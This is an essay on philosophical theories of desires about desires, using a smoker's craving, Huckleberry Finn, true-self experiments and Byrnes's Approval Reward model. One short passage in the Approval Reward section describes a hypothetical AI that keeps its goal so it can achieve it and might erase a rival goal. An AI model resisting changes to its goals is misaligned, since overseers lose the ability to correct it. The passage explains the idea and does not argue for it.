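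The strength of a desire doesn't determine whether it is a person's own. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. The urge may be powerful for a second or two, but she places no value on drowning the child, not even a small value outweighed by the value of not doing so. If Watson is right, someone can have a desire, and even act on it, without placing any value on what she desires.

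### Frankfurt's addicts

The modern discussion starts with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which ranks desires by what they are about. First-order desires are desires to do something, such as smoke. Second-order desires are about having or lacking first-order ones, like a smoker's wish not to want a cigarette. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a certain desire to be one's will. A therapist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

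Frankfurt then describes three people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, and when he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which moves him. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt was interested in free will, which Pomona College's course notes sum up as being free to will what one wants to will. None of the three has free will by that test, since even the willing addict's craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But the willing addict, unlike the unwilling one, has made the craving his own.

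The smoker in the opening example is an unwilling addict. Psychiatrists would call her craving ego-dystonic, meaning that it clashes with how she wants to be. Her neighbour, who loves smoking and would miss the craving, has an ego-syntonic one, which fits how he wants to be. The two cravings might be neurally identical. The smokers differ in what else they want, so a scientist who studied only the cravings could not tell which one its owner endorses.

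### The regress

Watson asked why a second-order desire should count as more truly a person's own, since it is only another desire competing with the rest. Suppose the smoker wants to be rid of her craving because her mother nagged her about cigarettes for twenty years. She might resent that wish as much as she resents the craving. To show that the wish is her own, we could look for a third-order desire to be moved by it, but the same question arises about that desire, and then about a fourth-order one. Either the series never ends or it stops somewhere for no good reason. Frankfurt had also conceded that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, which makes it harder to see why those volitions should determine which desires are a person's own.

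His essay already contained a brief answer. When a person identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question about them remains. Watson thought this arbitrary. If commitment is what matters, a person could commit herself directly to quitting, and the hierarchy would be unnecessary.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the result, and check the check, without end. But if she gets the same answer twice and has no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. Similarly, the smoker can stop asking whether she really wants to quit once she is confident that more thought would not change her mind. Her confidence makes it reasonable to stop, but a person who had absorbed her mother's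 opinions thoroughly enough would be just as confident.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt instead says that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is the absence of restlessness or any inclination to change things. Because it isn't another attitude, there is nothing further to endorse and the regress stops. Michael Bratman objected that someone might lack any inclination to change because she is depressed or exhausted. Frankfurt had tried to exclude such cases by requiring that her contentment come from understanding and evaluating her own state of mind. But an evaluation is an attitude, so Watson could ask what makes it hers.

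The later view also makes wholeheartedness an ideal. In *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, Brunning (2015) attributes to Frankfurt the claims that ambivalence is irrational, undermines action and is a form of self-betrayal. Brunning replies that mixed feelings are familiar and mostly harmless. Building on a suggestion by David Velleman, he argues that people usually suffer from how they respond to their ambivalence rather than from the ambivalence itself. He makes an exception for what he calls obstructive ambivalence, which reflects a distortion in someone's ability to be moved by her desires and so to make decisions. He adds that ambivalence can be part of a person's identity, in which case losing it could be a tragedy.

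If identification requires satisfaction, using endorsement to find a person's values can miss some of them. Many smokers are in two minds at every level. They would like to stop craving cigarettes, but they would also be sorry to lose the craving, because the best conversations of their working week happen on smoking breaks. They therefore identify with neither side, and the test finds no value, although an ordinary observer would see two.

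### Judgements, plans and emotions

Watson's own proposal has no hierarchy of desires. He distinguishes a person's motivational system, the considerations that move her to act, from her valuational system, the considerations that combine with her factual beliefs to yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. To value something is to judge it good or worth pursuing, as the smoker judges her health worth protecting. Her craving belongs only to her motivational system. Her judgement is about cigarettes and lungs rather than about her desires, so it is not obvious how the regress would start.

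According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, R. Jay Wallace holds a related view that desires become autonomous when people affirm the ends those desires aim at, rather than the desires themselves. This is a more believable description of how people think than Frankfurt's. For example, a smoker who lies awake thinking about quitting is usually thinking about her children, and only occasionally about how her motives are structured.

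Watson later noticed a gap in his account. A person can throw herself into something without judging it best, just because it is fun or thrilling. The smoker might decide that an early night would be better, go out dancing anyway, smoke half a packet and regret none of it. She isn't the victim of an alien force, and it would be odd to say the evening had nothing to do with what she cares about.

David Lewis, who argued against identifying desires with beliefs about goodness, kept valuing on the side of desire. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. His example is an addict who desires his high, hates himself for it and wishes he desired an ordinary state of mind instead. Lewis concludes that the addict values the ordinary state, which he may not desire at all. Likewise, the smoker values her health if she wants to want it, even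 on an afternoon when health leaves her cold. (Lewis goes on to define what is valuable by what people would value under ideal conditions, which is a further step.)

His definition of valuing as desiring to desire gives a short answer to the regress. A third-order desire is then a desire to value something, so a smoker who wishes she cared less about health has a wish about her values, and the wish doesn't change them. But Frankfurt's therapist, who desires to desire the drug and plainly doesn't value it, is a problem for the definition. A defender can require that a person want the desire for its own sake, not as a means to something else, such as understanding patients. A milder form of Watson's complaint also remains. Even if this is what "valuing" means, it is unclear why a desire should carry more weight for being about another desire.

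Bratman looks for that authority in planning. On his account, a person's standpoint consists of self-governing policies, which are general intentions about which of her desires to treat as reasons when she decides what to do. The smoker has such a policy if she has settled that a craving will no longer count as a reason to light up. Unlike a wish, a policy involves commitment, so she will plan around it, perhaps by taking her coffee somewhere she can't smoke, and won't reopen the question every lunchtime. She can lapse and still have the policy. Bratman's answer to Watson is that these policies give a person's life continuity over months and years, which a passing desire doesn't do, and that this gives them a claim to count as her standpoint. He also borrows Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction and requires that she have no conflicting policy.

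A policy needn't follow from a judgement about what is best. Someone may think that a life in music and a life in medicine would be equally good, and settle on music. This is an advantage over Watson's account, which gives no more reason to call music her value than medicine. But a smoker who only wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, and hasn't decided anything, has no policy about them. People can also feel estranged from their own policies, like an executive who has answered emails at midnight for so many years that she no longer knows why.

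The fullest definition is Samuel Scheffler's. In *Valuing* (2010), he argues that valuing something involves at least four things:

1. believing that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. being susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
3. being disposed to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate;
4. being disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action.

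If the smoker values her health in this sense, a persistent cough frightens her, a clear scan relieves her, and she thinks both feelings make sense. She also gives some weight to the harm to her lungs when deciding what to do. She may long for a cigarette just as intensely, but she doesn't believe that smoking is worthwhile or that the longing is warranted.

Unlike Watson's account, Scheffler's distinguishes valuing something from believing it is valuable. Most people would agree that playing the oboe is valuable, but very few of them value it themselves. Similarly, a smoker who sincerely agrees that health is important, but feels nothing about her own and never considers it when making decisions, would not value her health. A drawback of the definition is that many people will meet only two or three of the conditions for valuing a given thing, and it is unclear how to describe their attitude.

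### Huckleberry Finn

All these accounts give the reflective side of a person some privilege over her impulses. This seems right when the impulse is a craving, but much less so in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which Jonathan Bennett brought into the philosophical debate in 1974.

Huck is travelling down the Mississippi by raft with Jim, who has escaped slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing, and as they get closer to free territory, his conscience torments him about the wrong he is doing to Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he finds he can't do it, and lets them believe that there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak. Much later, he writes a letter telling the owner where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim's kindness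 to him, says "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears up the letter.

On Watson's account, Huck on the river values returning Jim, because that is what he judges he ought to do. Lewis's definition gives the same result if Huck wishes he were keener to do it, as his shame suggests. On Frankfurt's early theory, Huck's sympathy would probably count as the same kind of desire as the unwilling addict's craving. Bratman's account is harder to apply, because it depends on a person's policies and Huck barely has one. After the scene in the canoe, he decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves in future to do whichever comes handiest.

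Under Scheffler's conditions, the answer depends on what Huck is supposed to be valuing. He doesn't value helping slaves escape, since he believes it is wrong and regards his reluctance to betray Jim as a failing. But he may well value Jim. He thinks Jim is a good man, feels terrible after playing a cruel trick on him, thinks he ought to feel terrible, and apologises. Huck's principles don't forbid him to be fond of Jim, and his fondness largely explains how he acts in both scenes.

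#### The whole self

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whose theory of desire as reward-based learning came later, drew a stronger conclusion in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a motive expresses a person only when she endorses it, Huck's sympathy for Jim doesn't express Huck, any more than a kleptomaniac's compulsion expresses the kleptomaniac.
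2. A person deserves credit for a good action only so far as the action expresses who he is.
3. Huck deserves a good deal of credit for protecting Jim.
4. So his sympathy does express him, although he doesn't endorse it.

Arpaly and Schroeder propose integration in place of endorsement. A motive expresses a person to the extent that it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep parts of her. A deep motive is hard to dislodge and influences how she thinks, feels and acts. Huck's sympathy has built up over weeks on the raft and fits his general decency. The unwilling addict's craving is powerful, but it conflicts with almost everything else he cares about. So they can agree with Frankfurt about the addict without giving reflection any special authority.

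One reply is that the argument concerns which actions reflect well or badly on a person, not what the person values. A coward's fear may express his character perfectly, and we may think less of him for it, but it doesn't follow that he values his safety above his honour. Huck's kindness could likewise be part of his character without being one of his values. I think this is the best response available to a defender of endorsement, though it makes values a smaller part of a person than one might have hoped.

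Another reply is based on the scene where Huck tears up the letter. By then he has considered both courses, and he resolves to steal Jim out of slavery again even though he expects to be damned for it. Frankfurt and Bratman could both say that in making this decisive commitment he has come to endorse his loyalty to Jim, while still believing it wicked. The reply doesn't help Watson, and it doesn't apply to the earlier scene in the canoe.

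Watson's defenders could instead say that Huck does judge Jim worth protecting, but lacks the words for it because the moral vocabulary he grew up with can't express that judgement. This is probably partly true. But if every steady, intelligent sympathy counts as an unspoken judgement, Watson's account will match Arpaly and Schroeder's in practice, and a person's avowed judgements will lose their special role.

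The whole-self account also has problems. Huck's belief about slavery is deep too, or it would not torment him. Or suppose a smoker has built her friendships, working day and idea of herself around cigarettes over thirty years. Her craving might be better integrated than her wish to quit, which began recently after a worrying X-ray. On the whole-self account, the craving would then seem to express her better, even if she hates it.

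### Whose values decide?

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that readers' intuitions about Huckleberry Finn and Frankfurt's addict come from their own opinions about what is good or bad, and that endorsement has nothing to do with it. Readers today think slavery was an atrocity, and most think addiction is bad for people. Knobe starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Now suppose Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because all her friends use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion as firmly as she rejected the craving, yet few people would say that her true self is the part that wants to start using heroin.

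Knobe adds a case in which neither option seems better, to remove the influence of heroin. Sandra, now an undergraduate, stays up at night reading about subject A, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study B and wants to stop wanting A. Knobe says that most people see the desire for A as closer to her true self, the opposite of what one would expect from endorsement theories. He gives no figures for this case, and the story may bias the answers, since people often see staying up late to read about a subject as a sign of a vocation.

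Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people are more likely to attribute behaviour to someone's true self when they approve of it. In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of a person whose behaviour had changed. Some changes were for the better, some for the worse, and some neutral, such as a switch between kinds of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest and most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (the things he had learned from society or others), or neither. They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better.

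Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and published their plan before collecting the data. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, and on average attributed 2.72 of the good, 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral changes to the true self. For alcoholism, the case nearest to the smoker's, 65% of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, against 35% of those who read about a change for the worse. The effect was smaller than in the original study. It vanished for a story about a romantic partner and reversed for one about a boss, where 44% attributed the improvement to the true self and 59% attributed the decline to it.

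"Good" in that study meant good in the experimenters' opinion. The second study tested the judge's own values. Newman and colleagues gave 201 liberals and conservatives eight stories, half of which described a change that conservatives would tend to welcome, such as from atheist to religious, and half a change that liberals would, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated how far the person's true self had been calling for the change all along. Each side favoured the changes it approved of, but only slightly: the interaction between politics and type of story accounted for about 4% of the relevant variation. In Lee and Feldman's replication the figure was 35%. Their average ratings, on a nine-point scale, were:

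| | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The 160 participants who called themselves independents rated both kinds of change about the same (5.75 and 5.64). This makes it hard to doubt that observers' values affect who they think a stranger is "deep down". But conservatives still placed the liberal changes a little above the middle of the scale, so people don't simply deny that a change they dislike is authentic.

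Neither study tests endorsement directly, because the stories describe a change in conduct or belief, not a conflict between what a person wants and what he wants to want. A third study by Newman and colleagues comes closer. It describes a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflict with his considered beliefs, and varies whether the feelings or the beliefs favour it. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses the real case behind the question, that of Mark Pierpont, a Christian preacher attracted to men. If Knobe's hypothesis is right, people who value a homosexual orientation will locate Pierpont's true self in his attraction, and people who think it bad will locate it in his faith. In the experiment, observers' moral views affected their judgements whether the feeling or the belief was on the side they favoured. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat this study, so it has less support than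 the other two.

People might also use "true self" differently from "values", since it is a grander phrase. Knobe and Erica Roedder had earlier asked people about valuing itself. Their character George lives in a racist society and believes he should advance his own race at the expense of others. Like Huck, he has feelings that conflict with his racist beliefs. He feels guilty when he harms people of other races, sometimes acts on the guilt, and wishes he could stop feeling it. People were more willing to say that George values racial equality than to say, in a reversed version, that an egalitarian with racist urges values racism. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, connect this pattern, and similar ones in judgements about happiness, weakness of will and praise, to the belief that the true self is good.

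These results weaken one common argument for endorsement, that it matches our intuitions about addicts. If the smoker's friends say that her wish to quit is the real her, they may partly be expressing disapproval of smoking. But the experiments measure how observers attribute selves and values, and they can't show that the observers are right. Some psychologists infer that no true self exists, but Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* questions this inference. Frankfurt and Watson need only a difference between desires that a person endorses and desires that she doesn't, not a hidden essence. A liberal and a conservative who disagree about which side of Pierpont is the true one can still agree about which desire he wishes he didn't have.

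## How a brain could come to have desires about its own desires

The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving comes from the same brain as the craving. Frankfurt and his critics argued about what authority such a wish has and mostly took its existence for granted. An account of where it comes from has to explain how a brain can be for or against one of its own wants, and why this smoker is against the craving and not against the wish to quit.

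### Thoughts about an urge

In Byrnes's model, the brain gives every thought a valence, including thoughts about the thinker. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. Sometimes the idea of smoking right now is very appealing, and she smokes. But she will almost certainly notice that her attempts to quit keep failing because of the urge. Since the urge is an obstacle to something she wants, the thought "I feel an urge to smoke" becomes unpleasant in its own right, just as the thought of a locked door would if she were trying to leave. This requires no special faculty, because the ordinary learning process can attach a valence to a concept about herself.

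Byrnes calls such thoughts self-reflective and uses them to explain the psychiatrists' terms. A desire is ego-dystonic if the thought of having it has negative valence, and ego-syntonic if that thought has positive valence. If someone likes to think of herself as honest, a plan that fits this self-image becomes more appealing to her. The effect is often small, because other aspects of the plan may be more prominent in her mind.

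Which aspects are prominent can settle what she does. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on attention. For the smoker, with w as the share of attention that goes to relief, this gives

valence = w × relief + (1 − w) × self-image

Suppose the relief of a cigarette is worth +4 to her, and the picture of herself as someone who gives in to cigarettes is worth −3. After lunch she thinks mostly about the relief, so its weight, w, is 0.8. The total is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = +2.6, and she smokes. If she had instead pictured herself from the outside, standing by the bins in the rain, w might have been 0.2. The total would then have been 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.6, and she would not have smoked. The total is positive only when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Only w differs between the two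 cases, so a smoker who decides at noon to quit for good and smokes at one need not have changed how much she values either the relief or the picture of herself.

The averaging rule is crude. The thought "soon I'll be free of cigarettes" includes the concept of cigarettes, and the more she hates being hooked, the better the thought feels, whereas a simple average would make it feel worse. Byrnes, who says he doesn't know the details, answers that "cigarettes as the thing I'm escaping" is a separate concept with its own valence. This fits the rule to the example but makes it hard to test, since one could explain any awkward result by finding another concept in the thought.

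### Why people profess the better desire

Speaking is also an act, and on this model people say something when the thought of saying it has positive valence. Speaking makes a person think about how the listener will take her words, so her self-image gets most of her attention. The cigarettes she will or won't smoke are further off and count for less. Suppose that quitting simply reverses the two invented values, costing her 4 in relief and adding 3 to her self-image:

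| What she considers doing | Relief | Self-image | Valence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking now | 0.8 × 4 | 0.2 × (−3) | +2.6 | She smokes |
| Saying "I want to go on smoking" | 0.2 × 4 | 0.8 × (−3) | −1.6 | She doesn't say it |
| Saying "I'm going to quit" | 0.2 × (−4) | 0.8 × 3 | +1.6 | She says it |
| Throwing the packet away | 0.8 × (−4) | 0.2 × 3 | −2.6 | She keeps it |

She means it when she says she will quit. Byrnes thinks people's professed values are biased towards their self-image even when they are sincere, and even when they are talking only to themselves. The model predicts the direction of this bias but not its size, which experiments on self-report would have to measure.

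It also doesn't predict which desires will flatter a person's self-image. On a building site where everyone smokes and laughs at health fanatics, a smoker could find it harder to announce that she means to quit than to actually quit.

### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that human brains have an innate reward triggered by other people's approval, which he calls Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good when the other person seems pleased and unpleasant when she seems displeased. The reward then generalises to imagined reactions, so a person can get a little of it by picturing what a friend would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day, and that it explains why people seek credit, avoid blame, follow norms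 and take pride in following them when nobody is watching.

Byrnes claims that the desires people regard as truly their own are approximately those that "would impress our friends and idols". A man might like both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends love the outdoors and find reading a bit sad, he will probably think of the walk as what he really wants and the book as a bad habit. If his friends were bookish, he would regret that restlessness had kept him from his reading. The two desires could be equally strong in both cases. Byrnes's explanation is that picturing oneself as having a desire is close to picturing oneself as others would, so their approval largely determines how that picture feels.

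An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, but to take no pride in following them unobserved. Approval Reward responds to what a person is thinking, so the smoker can be ashamed of a craving nobody else knows about.

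One part of the brain's reward function supplies most of the desires that people endorse, and the other parts mostly supply urges. People often say instead that urges come from human nature and considered desires from reason. Byrnes, who heard this from a senior funder of AI safety research, thinks it is wrong but contains some truth.

### How wanting something can itself seem good or bad

Byrnes distinguishes three routes by which wanting a thing, as opposed to having it, can come to seem good or bad:

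1. **Results.** Wanting something makes a person more likely to get it. If getting it would be good, so is wanting it.
2. **Other minds.** Other people may be able to tell what she wants and treat her accordingly, as when a friend sees her looking at someone else's cigarette.
3. **Her own reward system.** Part of it may respond directly to her thoughts and plans, including thoughts about what she wants.

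Approval Reward works mainly through a person's own reward system. Byrnes adds that other people play some part, since most people are bad at hiding their intentions.

An agent that lacked Approval Reward and judged its desires only by their results would be very unlike a human. Byrnes imagines an AI that can plan ahead and wants to cure cancer. It is more likely to succeed if it goes on wanting a cure, so it will want to keep that goal until it has found one. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to take the same intermediate steps. If the AI had two goals, it could in theory pursue one better by erasing the other. Byrnes tentatively expects it to divide its time between them instead, because each would bring diminishing returns.

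The results of the smoker's two desires give her a reason to prefer one only if something else favors it. Her craving makes it harder to quit, but her wish to quit makes it just as hard to get relief. If she had only these two wants, she would be torn between them and have no reason to disown either. On Byrnes's hypothesis, she sides with quitting because the people she admires think well of it. Her other goals could also lead her to side with quitting, since health helps with nearly everything else she cares about, including seeing her children grow up, and a cigarette helps with very little. Byrnes can accept this, because he says only that approval is the main source of endorsed desires. But it makes smoking a poor test of his hypothesis, and the example of the man choosing between a book and a walk is a better one.

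### Why people let their goals change

People often welcome changes in what they want. They admire others who grow or keep an open mind, and on Byrnes's account this admiration is enough to make them want to be like that too. But they don't welcome every change. They distinguish growth from brainwashing, and their standards for telling them apart can also change. A fourteen-year-old girl may find her first cigarette foul but wish she liked it because the older girls do. Twenty years later, surrounded by other parents, she may wish she didn't like smoking. She doesn't have to regard her earlier or later self as an enemy at either age.

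This is only a first approximation, and Byrnes gives two reasons why approval can also preserve desires. First, someone who hopes to impress a particular person next month has a reason to keep that goal, as she would with any other goal. Second, the desires a person endorses affect whom she admires, and the imagined approval of the people she admires then supports those desires.

The shard theorist Quintin Pope expects much more resistance to change. In his contribution to *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, he argues that because the brain prunes circuits it doesn't use, circuits that steer a person into using them should last longer. He thinks the circuits behind people's values do this. His example is someone who learned early not to steal and later encounters utilitarianism, which might favour robbing a bank if the money would make enough people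 happy. She can keep her older value by rejecting utilitarianism, applying it only to matters such as charity, or adopting a version that includes a rule against theft.

Pope's idea would explain why values get harder to change with age. It would also mean that a value could influence how a person reflects even if she has no view about whether she ought to have that value. But someone replying in the thread called the claim about self-preserving circuits "pretty strong", and Pope supports it mainly by showing how many familiar attitudes it would explain.

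#### Goals as part of an identity

Lukas Gloor's account of life goals falls between these two. He thinks people adopt a life goal much as they choose a career, by imagining their future with the goal and comparing it with a future without it. They choose the option that leaves them most satisfied with their decision at the time, which may not be the one they expect to make them happiest. If the new identity is rewarding at first, they are more likely to develop the mental habits that protect it from drift. If it immediately gets in the way of their other needs, it probably won't last.

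Approval could easily be what makes the new identity rewarding, so Gloor and Byrnes may be describing one process at different levels. But they seem to disagree about what happens once the identity has formed. Suppose the smoker quits to please a partner, comes to think of herself as a non-smoker, and then the partner leaves. If being a non-smoker has become a life goal, she should stay off cigarettes, because a life goal no longer depends on the need that led to it. If her wish depends only on approval, it should weaken unless she finds someone else to impress.

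Gloor also says he recognises a right decision by the absence of certain fears, including the fear that he is caving in to social pressure. This is hard to explain for anyone who traces endorsement to approval. Byrnes could answer that people admire independence, so the fear of caving in is a fear of disapproval. That may be correct, but one could explain almost any motive in a similar way.

### Objections to the approval hypothesis

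Several readers of Byrnes's essay complained that the concept is too broad. His example is a person saving up for a car, which he argues feels good straight away because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it, or at least imagines telling them. One commenter, shuming hu, agrees that the good feeling is immediate but attributes it to a sense of progress, which need not involve anyone's approval. Hu's ageing parents took up exercise partly to please their child, but also because they had come to think it worth doing. Another reader could not see what the hypothesis predicts that its rivals don't.

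Byrnes accepts that approval is one of dozens of innate drives and that others can support long plans too. A hungry person may spend an hour getting food even if the errand embarrasses her. The car example could become a test if the saver wanted something that everyone she admires would find ridiculous, and told nobody about it. If she still enjoyed watching the money add up, progress would explain her enjoyment better than approval would.

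#### How punishment began

A more specific objection is that approval explains why someone would be honest among people who admire honesty, but explains less clearly why she would punish a liar. Punishing him will impress onlookers only if they take it as a sign that she values honesty, and they would have had no chance to learn to see it that way in a group where nobody had ever punished anyone. Approval can therefore keep punishment going, but some other motive must have started it.

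Byrnes's reply has two stages. In the first, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice gets angry and begins to treat her as an enemy. No norm is involved yet, but everyone learns from such conflicts that people get angry at behaviour they dislike. In the second stage, Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty, and she can do so by getting angry with Ella, who has told a lie.

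The reply is plausible, but accepting it means accepting the main point, that anger at being thwarted comes first and approval builds on it. Byrnes also says he hasn't worked out how Alice's brain comes to class Beth as an enemy. If he is right about the sequence, some endorsed desires, such as the wish to be someone who stands up to cheats, may come as much from anger as from approval.

#### Endorsing what one's community rejects

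Some people keep a desire that almost everyone around them condemns. One of Byrnes's critics mentions Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Approval explains well why the colleagues rejected his advice, since they would have looked foolish taking it seriously, but it is much less obvious how approval explains why Semmelweis kept urging it.

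Byrnes answers that rebels take their norms from elsewhere. They may admire a historical figure, a film character or the ideal of being true to oneself. Huckleberry Finn fits this quite well. His conscience repeats what his town would say, and the kindness he remembers before tearing up the letter includes Jim calling him the best friend he ever had. But if the admirer can be imaginary, one can always find one for a dissenter after the event. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would have to identify the admirer in advance, or change the admirer and see whether the desires changed.

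One reader claims to have tried this by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character. The reader, who had been "pathologically selfless", began to take pride in acting for personal benefit, which had almost never happened before. Some other feelings vanished, including most of the reader's reaction to the deaths of loved ones. This account is relevant because it describes what happened when the imagined person changed, but it is a single anonymous report, and many other things could have caused the effects.

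#### The missing circuit

There is little direct neural evidence for this account. Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a "compassion / spite circuit" centred on a few small, hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark another person as friend or enemy, and he says the details of how Approval Reward works remain open.

He bases his case for an innate drive partly on behaviour. Children care about approval early and reliably, people differ in how much they care, and most can't stop caring even when approval has no practical consequences. He also thinks that, because of how learning works, a motive needs either a reward within about a second or a conscious thought of the goal it serves. People who follow a norm are rarely thinking about the long-term benefits of a good reputation, so he concludes that there must be an immediate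 reward.

Ordinary learning could supply that reward without a special drive. A pleased parent tends to offer food, warmth and play, while an angry one tends to shout. Approval would then gain value of its own, just as the cigarette packet gained value from the puff that followed it. This too would happen in nearly everyone in the first years of life. The difference may not matter much for the origin of endorsed desires, because on both accounts approval is rewarding by the time a child has much of a self-image to protect.

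Sociopaths could provide better evidence. Byrnes thinks they have little or no Approval Reward, so their desires about their own desires should be weak or unusual. When a reader asked him about this, he said he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that his model fits well with what some sociopaths say about themselves, including that they lack a firm sense of self. This mildly supports the model, but he heard these statements before he explained them, so he didn't predict them.

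### Does an origin in approval discredit a desire?

Suppose Byrnes is right, and the smoker learns that she disowns her craving mainly because people she admires look down on smoking. She might conclude that her endorsement is worthless. The man with the book and the walk would have endorsed the opposite desire if he had different friends, though nothing about books or walks would have changed. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes describes a mafioso who takes pride in being immoral, and who may work out what his circle admires much as other people reason about morality. If the same process leads people to endorse honesty in one town and ruthlessness in the next, their endorsement is poor evidence that either is worth wanting. Byrnes says that if there is a moral truth independent of human drives and culture, people's deliberation would lead them to it only by happy coincidence.

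The opposite answer starts from the fact that the craving has an origin too. Byrnes compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long. Both desires consist of valence, but the first comes from social drives and the second from bodily drives. So even if there is no moral truth, that is no reason to sit down instead of seeking justice. By the same reasoning, if coming from a reward circuit discredits the smoker's wish to quit, it discredits her craving just as much, and she still has to decide whether to smoke.

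Approval and disapproval can also carry information. A child scolded for picking up a poisonous mushroom learns to avoid them without having to eat one. Some of the disapproval the smoker meets is snobbery, but some exists because smoking causes lung cancer.

One of Byrnes's readers was reminded of Adam Smith, who argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that they judge themselves through an imagined impartial spectator. If the smoker wanted only praise, she could smoke in secret and still be praised for quitting. If she wants to deserve it, she can ask whether the people she hopes to impress are fair and well informed, and ignore those who aren't. She may, as a sceptic will say, value fairness and knowledge because people approve of them, just as a child may learn arithmetic to please a teacher. The child can check a sum without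 the teacher, but it is harder to say what the smoker could check her standards against.

The debunking argument is strongest against a desire that rests only on approval. The smoker can ask whether she would still want to lose her craving if everyone she admired took up smoking. If she would, because of her cough and her children, it hardly matters that approval helped to start the wish. The man who is ashamed of reading in bed may find that his shame depends entirely on a few friends who like hiking. He then has a good reason to stop being ashamed, unless he decides that he cares about sharing his friends' enthusiasms.

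## Stated values and the reliability of self-report

The main way for other people to learn whether the smoker's wish to quit rests only on approval is to ask her. She might answer, "My health matters more to me than smoking." On one view, this statement defines her values. On a second, it estimates something in her mind that she can't observe. On a third, it commits her to her health and so helps to make itself true. Evidence that discredits the statement on one view may not discredit it on another.

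### Defining, estimating and committing

If a smoker's statement of her values defines them, she can hardly be wrong about them. In *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, Byrnes writes that he thinks most people use the word "values" roughly this way, except when the speaker is lying or confused. The smoker would be lying if she praised health only to get cheaper insurance, and confused if she said she valued "balance" without knowing what she meant. Sincere answers lean towards a flattering self-image, but on this view they still define her values.

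John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, think people are often wrong about their values. They describe values as a structure in the mind that a person can't access directly, so what she says about them is only her best guess. Their main evidence is how people talk. Someone will say that she thought she wanted to live by the sea but found it dull, or that the career she pursued in her twenties was really her parents' idea. These remarks sound like corrections to her earlier beliefs about what she wanted.

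In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people don't usually answer questions about what they want by looking for evidence about themselves. A smoker who is asked whether she wants to quit thinks about her lungs, her children and the smoking breaks, and makes up her mind. Moran calls an answer reached this way an avowal. He contrasts this with a woman in therapy who accepts, on her analyst's word, that she feels betrayed by her brother. She can report the feeling but can't avow it, because she can't find it when she thinks about him.

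Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who resolved yesterday to stop and is now near the gaming table. His resolution protects him only if he stands by it now, not if he treats it as a fact about his psychology and wonders whether it is strong enough to hold him back. The smoker's record also suggests that she will fail, but when she says "I'm going to quit" she isn't predicting that she will.

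Moran doesn't claim that avowals are infallible, and his account applies only to attitudes that respond to reasons. The smoker can decide whether to quit, but not whether to crave a cigarette after lunch.

### Reward as evidence about values

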